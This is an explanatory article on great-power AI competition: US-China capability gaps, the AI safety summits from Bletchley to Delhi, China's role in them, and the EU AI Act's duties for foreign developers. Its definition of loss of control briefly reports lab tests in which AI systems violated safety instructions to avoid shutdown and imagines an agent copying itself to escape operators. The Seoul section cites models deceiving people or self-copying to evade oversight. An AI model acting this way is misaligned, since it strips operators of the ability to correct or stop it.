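# Great-power competition over AI and China's place in international AI safety diplomacy

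## The four governments, their AI policies and the size of the American lead

The United States and China compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, to control the hardware behind them and to decide whose systems and rules other countries adopt. Companies in these two countries develop almost all leading general-purpose AI models, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by 40 experts, including two Americans and two Chinese. Both governments see AI as a source of economic and military strength. Experts in both countries also fear some of the same accidents and crimes. AI safety diplomacy is the attempt to deal with those dangers through talks and agreements between states. It became regular in November 2023, when Britain invited China to a summit at Bletchley Park. Three years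 later, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen. The European Union and the United Kingdom have smaller AI industries, but the EU wrote the first broad AI law and Britain set up the first government body to test advanced models.

### Five terms

A **frontier model** is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, was one in November 2026. Models lose this status quickly. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, fell from third in the world in July 2026 to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

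**Compute** is the processing power that trains and runs such models, most of it from specialised chips in data centres. Researchers measure training compute in arithmetic operations. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. It estimates 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4 (2025), more than twenty times as many, though this figure is much less certain.

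An **open-weight model** is a model whose learned parameters, or weights, anyone may download, run and modify. One example is GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai published in June 2026. A closed model such as Claude stays on servers that its developer controls. The United Nations panel rates an open-weight developer's ability to limit misuse as "almost none", because others can retrain the model and remove its safeguards. But open weights also benefit users, because their data can stay at home and the developer cannot revoke their access.

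An **AI safety institute** is a government-backed body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Britain's is the AI Security Institute, and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST.

**Loss of control** occurs when an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. For example, an AI agent (a system that plans and acts with little supervision) might copy itself to new machines faster than its operators can shut it down. The United Nations panel reports that, in laboratory tests, AI systems have violated their safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. These tests are far from a real loss of control, but the panel also finds that reliable methods for keeping control over highly autonomous systems are lacking.

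### What each government wants, and how it governs

The American government's main aim is to stay ahead in AI. In January 2025 Trump revoked President Biden's October 2023 order, which had imposed testing and reporting duties on AI developers, according to the law firm Linklaters. In July 2025 his administration published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*. The plan has three parts: fewer rules for developers, faster construction of data centres and power supply, and a foreign policy that sells American AI to allies and resists Chinese influence in international bodies. Trump signed three executive orders the same month, on what he called "woke" AI, on data centres and on exports, according to International Business Times UK's *Donald Trump Claims Overregulation Will Allow China To Beat US* (2025). The administration governs AI through presidential orders, government contracts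 and export controls rather than legislation.

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, is the main American instrument for frontier models, and it is voluntary. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. Under the official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark of cyber abilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government select together. Press accounts often shorten this to 30 days before public release, which is a later step. Under Section 3(c), nothing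 in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new AI models.

Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) point out in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the order never directly mentions testing and gives no purpose for the 30 days beyond establishing whether a model is covered. NIST has only a consultative role, although CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. The government could still stop a model without a licensing rule. On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the administration barred non-Americans from using Anthropic's Fable 5, and Anthropic switched the model off for everyone, as the Hindustan Times reported in *China is having another AI moment*. Washington lifted the curbs on 30 June. The order's disclaimer applies only to the section that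 contains it, and the government kept its other powers, including export controls.

China's government wants AI used across its economy and a larger say in international AI rules. It combines state-backed programmes with binding rules for AI services at home, and it is building institutions abroad. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish its World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2026, Tanner and colleagues report, and China's planning agency published an action plan for cooperation in eight areas, from computing to security governance. Chinese scholars present this approach as a balance between innovation and safety. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a collection from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that Washington's language of "winning the AI race" leaves too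 little room for work on shared risks. This argument also suits China's interests, since China is behind the United States in AI.

The EU regulates AI by statute, through the AI Act, which applies to companies that sell AI in the European market, wherever they are based. The European Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models. The EU wants AI that its citizens can trust and, increasingly, an AI industry of its own. In 2026 it postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems by 16 months, but the transparency rules took effect on 2 August. Europe has one major strength in hardware, the Dutch company ASML, which dominates the market for the machines that print the most advanced chips.

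Britain chose lighter regulation. In a 2023 white paper, its government left AI to existing regulators, each in its own field, and put off a general AI law. It wants to attract investment and to have more influence over AI safety than the size of its AI industry would give it. Its best-known source of influence is the technical expertise of the AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The institute began without any power to block the release of an AI model. It depends on companies' cooperation and on other governments' respect for its findings, including those on China.

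### How large is the American lead?

The American lead in computing power is very large. The United Nations panel reports that in 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI supercomputers, China 15% and the rest of the world 10%. The figures come from a dataset by the researcher Konstantin Pilz and colleagues. They count machines by where they are located, not by who uses them, and Chinese companies have rented capacity in data centres elsewhere in Asia. They also leave out any cluster that researchers do not know about. But the American share is five times China's, so even a large error would leave the United States far ahead.

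The capability gap is harder to measure. The usual method is to give many models the same tests, combine the scores into one index, and count the months between when an American model reaches a given score and when a Chinese model matches it, as Epoch AI does with its Epoch Capabilities Index. Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, whose analysis the Hindustan Times covered, compared results on public tests with results on private ones, whose questions are secret. Britain's AI Security Institute compared Chinese open-weight models with closed frontier models, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The newest estimates date from November 2026. Barry measured the gap in cyber for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall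 behind* contains a forecast.

| Source | Period or date | Comparison | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | since 2023 | best Chinese and best American models | 7 on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Tveit Ihle, in the Hindustan Times | before mid-June 2026 | Chinese and American models | 4 to 6 on public tests, 8 to 10 on private tests |
| AI Security Institute, in NDTV | July 2026 | Chinese open-weight and closed frontier models | 4 to 7, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
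| Epoch AI | since January 2026 | best open-weight and best closed models of any country | 4 on average |
| Barry | November 2026 | GLM-5.3 and the closed frontier, cyber abilities only | 6 to 7 |
| Tom's Hardware | November 2026 | forecast for Chinese models | up to 9 |

Tveit Ihle's result is the most useful for interpreting the others. Chinese laboratories appear, perhaps unwittingly, to train their models towards the published tests, so an index built on public tests will tend to overstate how good those models are. An American government study from May 2026 found a gap similar to his larger one. The two open-weight rows also need care, since they compare types of model and can stand in for a comparison of countries only because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Tom's Hardware wrongly treats Barry's cyber figure as a general gap. All the measurements miss models that outsiders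 cannot test. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to only about forty vetted partners, according to AI Central's *A week of new models*.

A reasonable rough estimate of the American lead in late 2026 is six to nine months. The lead seems to have narrowed until the summer and widened again in the autumn, as American companies released stronger models and Chinese companies had more trouble getting chips.

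Some sources give much smaller figures. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the lead of the best American model at 2.7% in March and called the gap "effectively closed", according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. The state-owned newspaper China Daily, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), gave around 3% in October. But on Artificial Analysis's index in late November, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, which is 28% lower than Claude Fable 5.2's 65. The firm had recently changed its method, which accounts for some of the difference. The percentage also depends on the test. On an easy test, all the leading models score close to the maximum, so the gap between them almost vanishes.

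Trump says the United States leads China in AI "by a lot". He used the phrase repeatedly in January 2026, and PolitiFact's *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI* compared it with the views of experts who measured the lead in months. In August he told technology executives that the country was "way ahead", according to IANS's *US way ahead of China in AI, says Trump* (2026). If he means a year or more, only the upper end of the expert ranges supports him. Epoch AI's widest gap was 14 months, and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told PolitiFact that a Chinese company takes "six to 18 months" to match a new best American model.

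### Why compute, capability and adoption give different answers

The country with five times as much compute does not get models five times as good. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, a 2025 model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and it scored 145 on the index. OpenAI's GPT-5, from the same year, took perhaps sixteen times as many, on a speculative estimate, and scored 150. A later company can reach a given level with less compute than the first company to get there, because methods spread and because it can train on a stronger model's outputs, a technique called distillation. Scarce compute also limits how many experiments researchers can run and how many customers a company can serve, which test scores don't measure.

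Adoption is a separate matter. The United Nations panel describes a chain from the technology to access, then to adoption inside firms and public services, and then to uneven diffusion through the economy. Price, skills and trust matter at each stage. GLM-5.2 was somewhat weaker than the best American models in mid-2026, but it cost about a sixth as much to run and overtook Anthropic's models in use on the developer platform OpenRouter, according to Geo News' *Inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). Some experts told Geo News that the American curbs on Fable 5 had helped GLM-5.2, since foreign developers saw the risk of relying on models that Washington could cut off. Worries about data security still kept many American banks and other regulated firms away from Chinese models.

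People who argue about the race often switch between these measures without saying so. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, calls the result a "but China" bundle, in which any Chinese strength becomes a reason not to regulate American companies. For example, PolitiFact's experts counted electricity as a Chinese advantage, and China does generate about twice as much as the United States. Qian replies that industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and that power cannot replace the advanced chips China lacks. That argument holds for the capability of frontier models over the next year or so, but it is weaker for adoption, where cheap power and a large manufacturing sector could matter a great deal.

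### Three things a safety agreement can ask of rivals

The size of the American lead matters for diplomacy because it limits what each side can safely promise. How much it matters depends on what an agreement requires.

The least demanding request is to **share information**. Governments can warn each other about a serious AI incident, or exchange research on how models fail. In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua wants channels for sharing information because a government may mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Neither side has to slow down, and the American lead hardly matters. Secrecy makes sharing difficult, because an honest account of an incident can expose a weakness or an ability that the other side did not know about.

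Rivals can also agree to **follow common standards** by testing models for the same dangers with comparable methods and applying similar safeguards when a model crosses a threshold. The United Nations panel notes that developers currently set their own thresholds, without outside verification. Common standards take time and money to follow, and a rival that only pretends to test gains a small advantage. Deciding who may examine whose models is also awkward.

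The hardest thing to ask of rivals is to delay a model, limit its training or give up a particular use. In 2024 Biden and Xi agreed on a narrow case, that humans must always control nuclear weapons. A general slowdown is far harder to agree on. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in an essay Qian quotes that democracies acting alone can slow down only by as much as they lead, or Chinese projects would pull ahead. By the estimates above, that lead is well under a year. A joint slowdown would remove this limit, but only if each side could check that the other was complying. Qian doubts that a bigger lead would help much, because officials and experts in Washington could not say how large a lead would be enough.

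Trump has rejected a slowdown but accepts that governments "can put guardrails" on AI, according to News' *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (2026). That position leaves room for shared information and common standards. After the Shenzhen meeting, he announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails" on "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI in general, though researchers use "superintelligence" only for systems beyond human ability. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) gives no details of what the guardrails would contain, when negotiations would start or how the two countries would apply them.

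## Britain's invitation to China: Bletchley Park and the summits that followed

The United States and China first signed a common text on the dangers of frontier AI in November 2023, at a summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had invited China against the wishes of part of his own party. At Bletchley and since, governments have met in two groups. A large one that includes China settles for general language, while a smaller one, which British ministers call "like-minded", works on testing models.

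### The invitation and its opponents

James Cleverly, then foreign secretary, confirmed the invitation in September 2023. According to HuffPost UK, he argued that Britain could not keep its public safe from the risks of AI if it excluded one of the leading AI nations. The timing was awkward because newspapers had just revealed that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for China, which he denied.

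Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) lists several government statements and decisions that opponents of the invitation could also cite. A foreign policy review from the same year called China an "epoch-defining and systemic challenge". Ministers had barred the Chinese company Huawei from Britain's 5G network, and Britain and its allies had blamed Chinese state-backed hackers for the 2021 attack on Microsoft's Exchange email software. But the review also left room for "open, constructive and predictable relations" with Beijing, so the invitation did not contradict official policy.

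Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, asked him to withdraw the invitation. She objected that the Chinese state had used technology in "its oppression of millions", and that the concerns that had led ministers to remove Huawei from 5G also applied to the summit (Forrest and Devlin, 2023, *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China*). She also thought no reasonable person could expect China to abide by anything agreed there. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, said engaging with China "only makes us look weak".

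Unlike some other critics of Beijing, Bob Seely, a Conservative MP who wanted a tougher China policy, called the invitation "broadly good news". He accepted the risk that Chinese officials would see what everyone else was doing and then go their own way, but he did not want to shut them out before talks began.

Sunak defended inviting China in a speech on 26 October. He said there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers, but admitted he could not be certain China would come. The United States had tightened its controls on the sale of AI chips to China on 17 October, and a day later Xi presented a Global AI Governance Initiative that opposed technological barriers. Chatham House thought Beijing was keeping open the option of withdrawing at the last minute.

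### How Britain limited China's part

China sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice-minister of science and technology. On the first day he shared the opening stage with the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. He called for cooperation on AI safety, and his delegation asked for more representation of developing countries, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*. He also defended the open release of AI models and said all nations had the right to develop AI. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, took this as an allusion to the chip controls (Henshall, 2023, *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*).

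Accounts conflict over whether China took part in the second day. Forrest and Devlin had written beforehand that Britain would not invite Chinese officials to it. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, said during the summit that "it might not be appropriate for China to join" some sessions of like-minded countries. But Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting Even Though UK Did Not* reported that, according to the Chinese science ministry, Wu had attended the ministerial meeting that day. Britain had not listed him among the participants, and he was not in the group photograph. A British spokesperson declined to comment. Protocol may be part of the explanation, because Wu was junior to the others there.

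The second day produced a statement on testing, and China's name is not on it. The Chinese ministry would not tell Reuters why China did not agree to the proposal. The public record does not show whether China refused, as Reuters' wording suggests, or was excluded, as Dowden's remark suggests.

### What the governments promised at Bletchley

Governments adopted the Bletchley Declaration on the summit's first day. It is a political statement that creates no legal duties and no body to monitor compliance. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists twenty-eight countries and the EU as having agreed to it. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

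The most important part of the declaration is its description of the danger. The signatories, including China and the United States, accept that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either through deliberate misuse or because a system does not follow human intentions. They are especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

Their promises about action are much weaker. They promise to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own risk-based policies, which may differ according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". They agree that companies building unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, and they encourage those companies to be open about their plans. They also resolve to support an international research network on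 frontier AI safety and to meet again in 2024. A government could keep all these promises without passing a law or delaying a model. It would also be hard to show that a government had broken them, so Truss's prediction about Chinese compliance is almost impossible to test.

The testing statement is also non-binding, but it is more specific about who should test frontier models, when, and for what. Ten countries and the EU supported it, as did companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, but no Chinese company did. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), these governments recognise a growing role in making sure that outsiders test the frontier models developed in their countries, before and after release, for dangers to national security and public safety. They plan to work towards common testing methods and, where they can do so safely, to share results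 with other countries where companies will deploy the model. They also expect to cooperate with governments that have "aligned interests", a phrase that would be hard to apply to China.

### Seoul, Paris and Delhi

The next three summits produced a changing pattern of signatures.

| Summit and text | Signatories | China | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023: Declaration | 28 countries and the EU at first | yes | yes | yes |
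| Bletchley, November 2023: testing statement | 10 countries and the EU | no | yes | yes |
| Seoul, May 2024: Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent | 10 countries and the EU | no | yes | yes |
| Seoul, May 2024: Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | no | yes | yes |
| Paris, February 2025: statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | 61 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | yes | no | no |
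| Delhi, February 2026: New Delhi Declaration | 89 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | yes | yes | yes |

**Seoul.** South Korea and Britain co-hosted this summit. Leaders met online on the first day, and the ten countries and the EU that had backed the Bletchley testing statement signed both of that day's texts, as the UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes* records. Ministers from a larger group met in person the next day, and Chinese officials attended. The ministers agreed to develop shared thresholds, meaning points at which a model's abilities would pose "severe risks" without safeguards. Their examples were a model that helps someone acquire chemical or biological weapons and one that evades human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself.

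The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* does not list China as a signatory, and The Independent confirmed that China took part in the talks but did not sign. Brazil and Ireland had also agreed to the Bletchley Declaration and are not on the Seoul list, although the EU's signature partly covers Ireland, so China's absence alone does not prove hostility. Still, common thresholds come closer than anything in the Bletchley Declaration to limiting what a country may develop, and this may have mattered to Beijing.

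Sixteen companies made separate promises at Seoul to publish how they measure the risks of their frontier models and to set thresholds beyond which they would consider the risks unmanageable. At least one of these companies was Chinese, and it went further on this subject than the Chinese government did.

At the Paris summit in February 2025, this time China signed the statement, along with France, India and the EU, while the United States and Britain refused. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) gave an early count of 58 countries, and Climate Action later reported 61. The Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) is mostly about access to AI, market concentration and the environment. According to a note in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), the statement covers only civil uses. It does not include the shared thresholds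 that ministers had wanted to discuss in time for Paris.

The United States and Britain had different reasons for refusing to sign. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry. The British government complained that the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. The statement was easy for China to sign because it supports open AI models and wider access for poorer countries, both of which Wu's delegation had asked for at Bletchley. China also accepted language about AI that is "human rights based", which put it under no practical pressure because no one would check whether it complied.

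**Delhi.** All three governments signed again in February 2026. The official list in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) has 89 entries, 87 of them countries, and includes Russia and Iran. The total reached 91 within days, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined the original 88, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). (The embassy's list already includes Bangladesh.)

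The declaration's text had to be very weak to attract such broad support. In it, the signatories "take note" of voluntary initiatives, such as a charter on access to AI resources and a collection of technical tools for trustworthy AI. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments. The declaration does not contain the word "safety" or mention catastrophic harm, which the same three governments had acknowledged at Bletchley. In *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, one attendee called Chinese participation "almost nonexistent" because the summit overlapped with Chinese New Year.

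Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, as Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported. The United Arab Emirates will follow in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit*.

### The institute network and the scientific report

Britain started two other projects at Bletchley, and China's place in them could hardly be more different.

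Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit, with £100 million of initial funding. The United States, Japan and Singapore soon founded similar institutes. The like-minded governments agreed in Seoul to connect these bodies in an international network. The institutes were to share information about the capabilities, limitations and risks of particular models, monitor safety incidents and make their technical work compatible. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, where its members presented a joint test of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from the American company Meta.

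China's absence from the network goes back to the second day at Bletchley. The network's founding text, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), refers to the testing statement in its opening paragraph, and the same governments signed both. China also had no comparable institute until 2025. There is also a good security argument for a small group. A detailed account of how a model helps with cyberattacks would be useful to an attacker, so institutes have reason to share it only with governments they trust.

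The International AI Safety Report, by contrast, involved Chinese experts from the start. Britain commissioned it at Bletchley as a "State of the Science" report led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, as a minister told the UK Parliament. It reviews published research on what advanced AI can do, what risks it poses and how well available safeguards work. An interim version appeared just before the Seoul summit, and the full report appeared in January 2025, before the Paris summit. China nominated Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences to the panel that advised on the interim version, and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University was a senior adviser to the report. Yao had already joined foreign scientists in an October 2023 paper that called for tighter regulation of advanced AI, as Henshall reported.

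Chinese scientists could work on the report because, unlike the network, it did not require anyone to hand over secrets or any government to accept an obligation. It relies largely on published evidence. The report therefore continued through the Seoul summit even though China did not sign the ministers' statement, which promised support for future editions. It also became a model for others. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) described the scientific panel that the United Nations was then planning as building on the British-funded report.

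### Two formats and their results

People who favour inclusion point out that China builds some of the world's most capable models. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University told Henshall that China's invitation was important for this reason. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative added that rivals can cooperate without being friends. He cited the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union both supported during the Cold War.

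Trager's example shows that rivals can cooperate, but not that they are likely to in this case. The treaty suited both superpowers because it mainly restrained other countries, and international inspectors check nuclear materials. The closest equivalent in AI would be a joint effort to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals. This would be harder because private companies develop the models and many publish the weights.

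Drexel argued for the other side. He said American diplomats often complain that they try to keep common problems such as climate change, space debris and biological risks separate from the wider rivalry, but China uses them as leverage. He also suspected that talking about AI safety might at least give China time to develop its own AI. If he is right, allies should first agree on rules among themselves, and not weaken them to get China to sign.

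The record partly supports each side. All the practical work on testing has come from the like-minded group. China, the United States and Britain have signed only two summit texts together, and these are among the most general of the series. Some of the optimism of 2023 now looks excessive. A week after Bletchley, Cuéllar (2023) called the summit a "major diplomatic breakthrough" that would help to reduce the risks of AI. It was a diplomatic breakthrough, but the participating governments did not turn it into common safeguards.

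It is less clear that leaving China out made the practical work possible. Britain founded its institute with its own money, and American companies gave it access voluntarily. A Chinese delegation at a summit would not have prevented either. The smaller group also has not kept all its promises. The Seoul signatories made common thresholds their main task, but in 2026 the United Nations panel found that developers still choose their own. The group also split in Paris, where France and the EU signed the summit statement alongside China, while the United States and Britain did not.

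Including China had modest benefits and few drawbacks. Both leading AI powers endorsed a statement that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, which later negotiators can quote, and the invitation helped to bring Chinese scientists into the International AI Safety Report. There is no public evidence that Chinese officials obtained anything sensitive at Bletchley, and British ministers had arranged the programme to make this unlikely. The objection that the invitation would lend legitimacy to a repressive government is harder to weigh, because it is a judgment about values that later events could not refute.

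The two formats also compete less directly than the argument in 2023 suggested. Allies can test many Chinese models without China's help because the weights are open, and Britain's institute has done so. But they need some arrangement with Beijing to see a Chinese model before its release or to learn of an accident inside a Chinese laboratory.

### British policy in 2026

British governments have continued to treat China as both a threat and a partner. In October 2025 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence service, said that Chinese state actors threatened national security "every day", according to L'Orient-Le Jour's *L'espionnage chinois, une menace quotidienne pour le Royaume-Uni* (2025). He cited cyber-espionage, secret transfers of technology and the harassment of dissidents. The spying case that had embarrassed Sunak's government in 2023 had just collapsed before trial.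 Critics accused Keir Starmer's Labour government of letting it collapse in order to protect relations with Beijing, which the government denied.

Starmer visited China early in 2026. On 2 June his foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, met her Chinese counterpart, Wang Yi, in Beijing for the two countries' 11th strategic dialogue. According to ECNS (2026), a Chinese state news service, Cooper said Britain was willing to expand cooperation in several areas, including AI. Wang wanted fair treatment for Chinese companies and asked Britain to define its national security concerns "within reasonable bounds". ECNS mentions no AI project, date or working group, so Cooper's offer on AI was at most a statement of goodwill.

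Andy Burnham, who succeeded Starmer as prime minister, has made AI a larger part of foreign policy. In September he told the UN General Assembly that AI would be central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The G20 again brings the United States and China together, but with far fewer governments than in Delhi. Britain hopes for a global agreement on what it calls "AI for Good", according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*. The G20 works by consensus, and Britain will have to keep the text of any agreement from becoming as vague as the New Delhi Declaration.

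Britain has meanwhile strengthened its ties with allies. In October it renewed a partnership on AI security with Canada that dates from May 2024. According to the governments' joint text, printed in The St Kitts Nevis Observer, the two countries will develop compatible security standards and share more information. They will send sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Their experts will regularly compare frontier capabilities and evaluation methods, and may exchange staff and coordinate tests. It is hard to imagine Britain offering China the intelligence channel or the staff exchanges.

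Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, made the most specific British proposal for China at the Doha Forum in Qatar on 5 December 2026. She said that "the Chinese government has a valuable voice" on AI. The West and China need not agree on everything, she said, but they could agree on "crisis hotlines and incident reporting, testing and evaluation", and on the principle that humans must remain in control (Wickham, *UK MI6 chief urges crisis hotlines to address 'unprecedented' AI danger*, Bloomberg). *UK MI6 spy chief warns of AI peril* (2026) reports that she also asked developers from the United States to China to open their models to independent testing before release, as in aviation and medicine.

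A hotline should be fairly easy to agree on, since Washington and Beijing had already announced an incident channel in September. Incident reporting is harder because of secrecy, as MI6 would presumably read any Chinese report. Metreweli's inclusion of testing is the bigger change from 2023, when Dowden suggested that some sessions were not appropriate for China and the agreement on testing went ahead without it. She may have meant common testing methods, which both sides would accept far more easily than access to each other's models. Her speech was not a formal offer from the British government to Beijing.

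## The EU AI Act and its effect on American and Chinese developers

Unlike the summit texts from Bletchley to Delhi, the EU's AI Act binds companies. It has been law since August 2024 and applies to American and Chinese developers that offer their models in Europe. The EU has few frontier developers of its own, so the Act is its main source of influence over the countries that have most of them. Large American developers have mostly accepted the rules for AI models, even while their government attacked European regulation. Chinese developers have signed and published very little, although European companies increasingly use their models.

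### When the Act binds a developer outside the EU

The Act regulates AI models and also the products that companies build on them, which it calls AI systems. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a foreign company has to check three things to know whether the rules for models apply to it:

1. The model must be general-purpose. The Commission normally assumes this if training took more than 10²³ operations and the model can produce language, images or video.
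2. The company must be the model's provider, meaning that it developed the model, or had someone else develop it, and offers it under its own name.
3. The company must have placed the model on the EU market. It does this when it first makes the model available there, whether through an online interface, a download, a cloud service or an app.

Under the Commission's interpretation of the AI Act, a Beijing laboratory that lets Europeans download its model weights is a provider, just as OpenAI is. That interpretation is not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over what the Act means.

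The Act reaches further for AI systems. It can apply to a company that uses a system outside the EU if people inside the EU use the output. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For EU Businesses Using China-Based AI Services* discusses a European group whose Chinese subsidiary uses DeepSeek or Kimi. Without this rule, the group could avoid the Act by doing its AI work in China and importing the results.

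### What the Act asks of model providers

Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They must also give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. A provider from outside the EU needs an authorised representative there. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation and representative requirements if they publish the weights under a free licence and do not charge for the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary.

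The Act adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models that are at least as capable as the most advanced ones and could therefore cause damage across the EU. Providers must test these models, including by attacking their safeguards, and assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the models and their hardware from theft and misuse. Open-source models are not exempt from these duties.

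The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. With the notification, the provider can argue that the model is less capable than the presumption implies. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply from when the model crossed the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel.

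OpenAI's GPT-5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, both from 2025, fall on opposite sides of the 10²⁵-operation threshold. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is roughly 6 × 10²⁵ operations, six times the threshold, so the presumption of systemic risk would apply even if the estimate were five times too high. For Kimi K2 Thinking, Epoch AI estimates 4 × 10²⁴, or 40% of the threshold, so Moonshot has only the basic duties unless the Commission designates the model.

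Yet the two models score almost the same on Epoch AI's capabilities index, so the threshold, though easy to apply, is a poor measure of ability. It also tends to favour Chinese companies, which have less compute. The Commission can correct this through designation, and the Act requires it to adjust the threshold as the technology changes.

Some Chinese companies may have received wrong advice about the threshold for systemic risk. *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), a legal commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, puts it at 70 billion parameters, but the Commission's guidance contains no such test.

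### Who signed the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025, translates these duties into concrete steps. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but the law also applies to companies that don't sign. The Commission accepts the Code as a way for signatories to show compliance, while other companies have to prove that their own methods are adequate.

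Kroet (2025) counted 26 companies among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The signatory list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, but no Chinese developers. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported that Meta refused to sign.

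Developers can legally stay off the list, but they may break the law if they fail to publish a training summary. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found 39 summaries by early August, only one of which came from a Chinese provider, MiniMax. The lab found none from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu or Tencent. American compliance was also patchy. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the summaries the lab graded got a C for transparency. Providers often named Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, without saying which version they had used, so publishers could not check whether their pages were in the data.

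### Enforcement since August 2026

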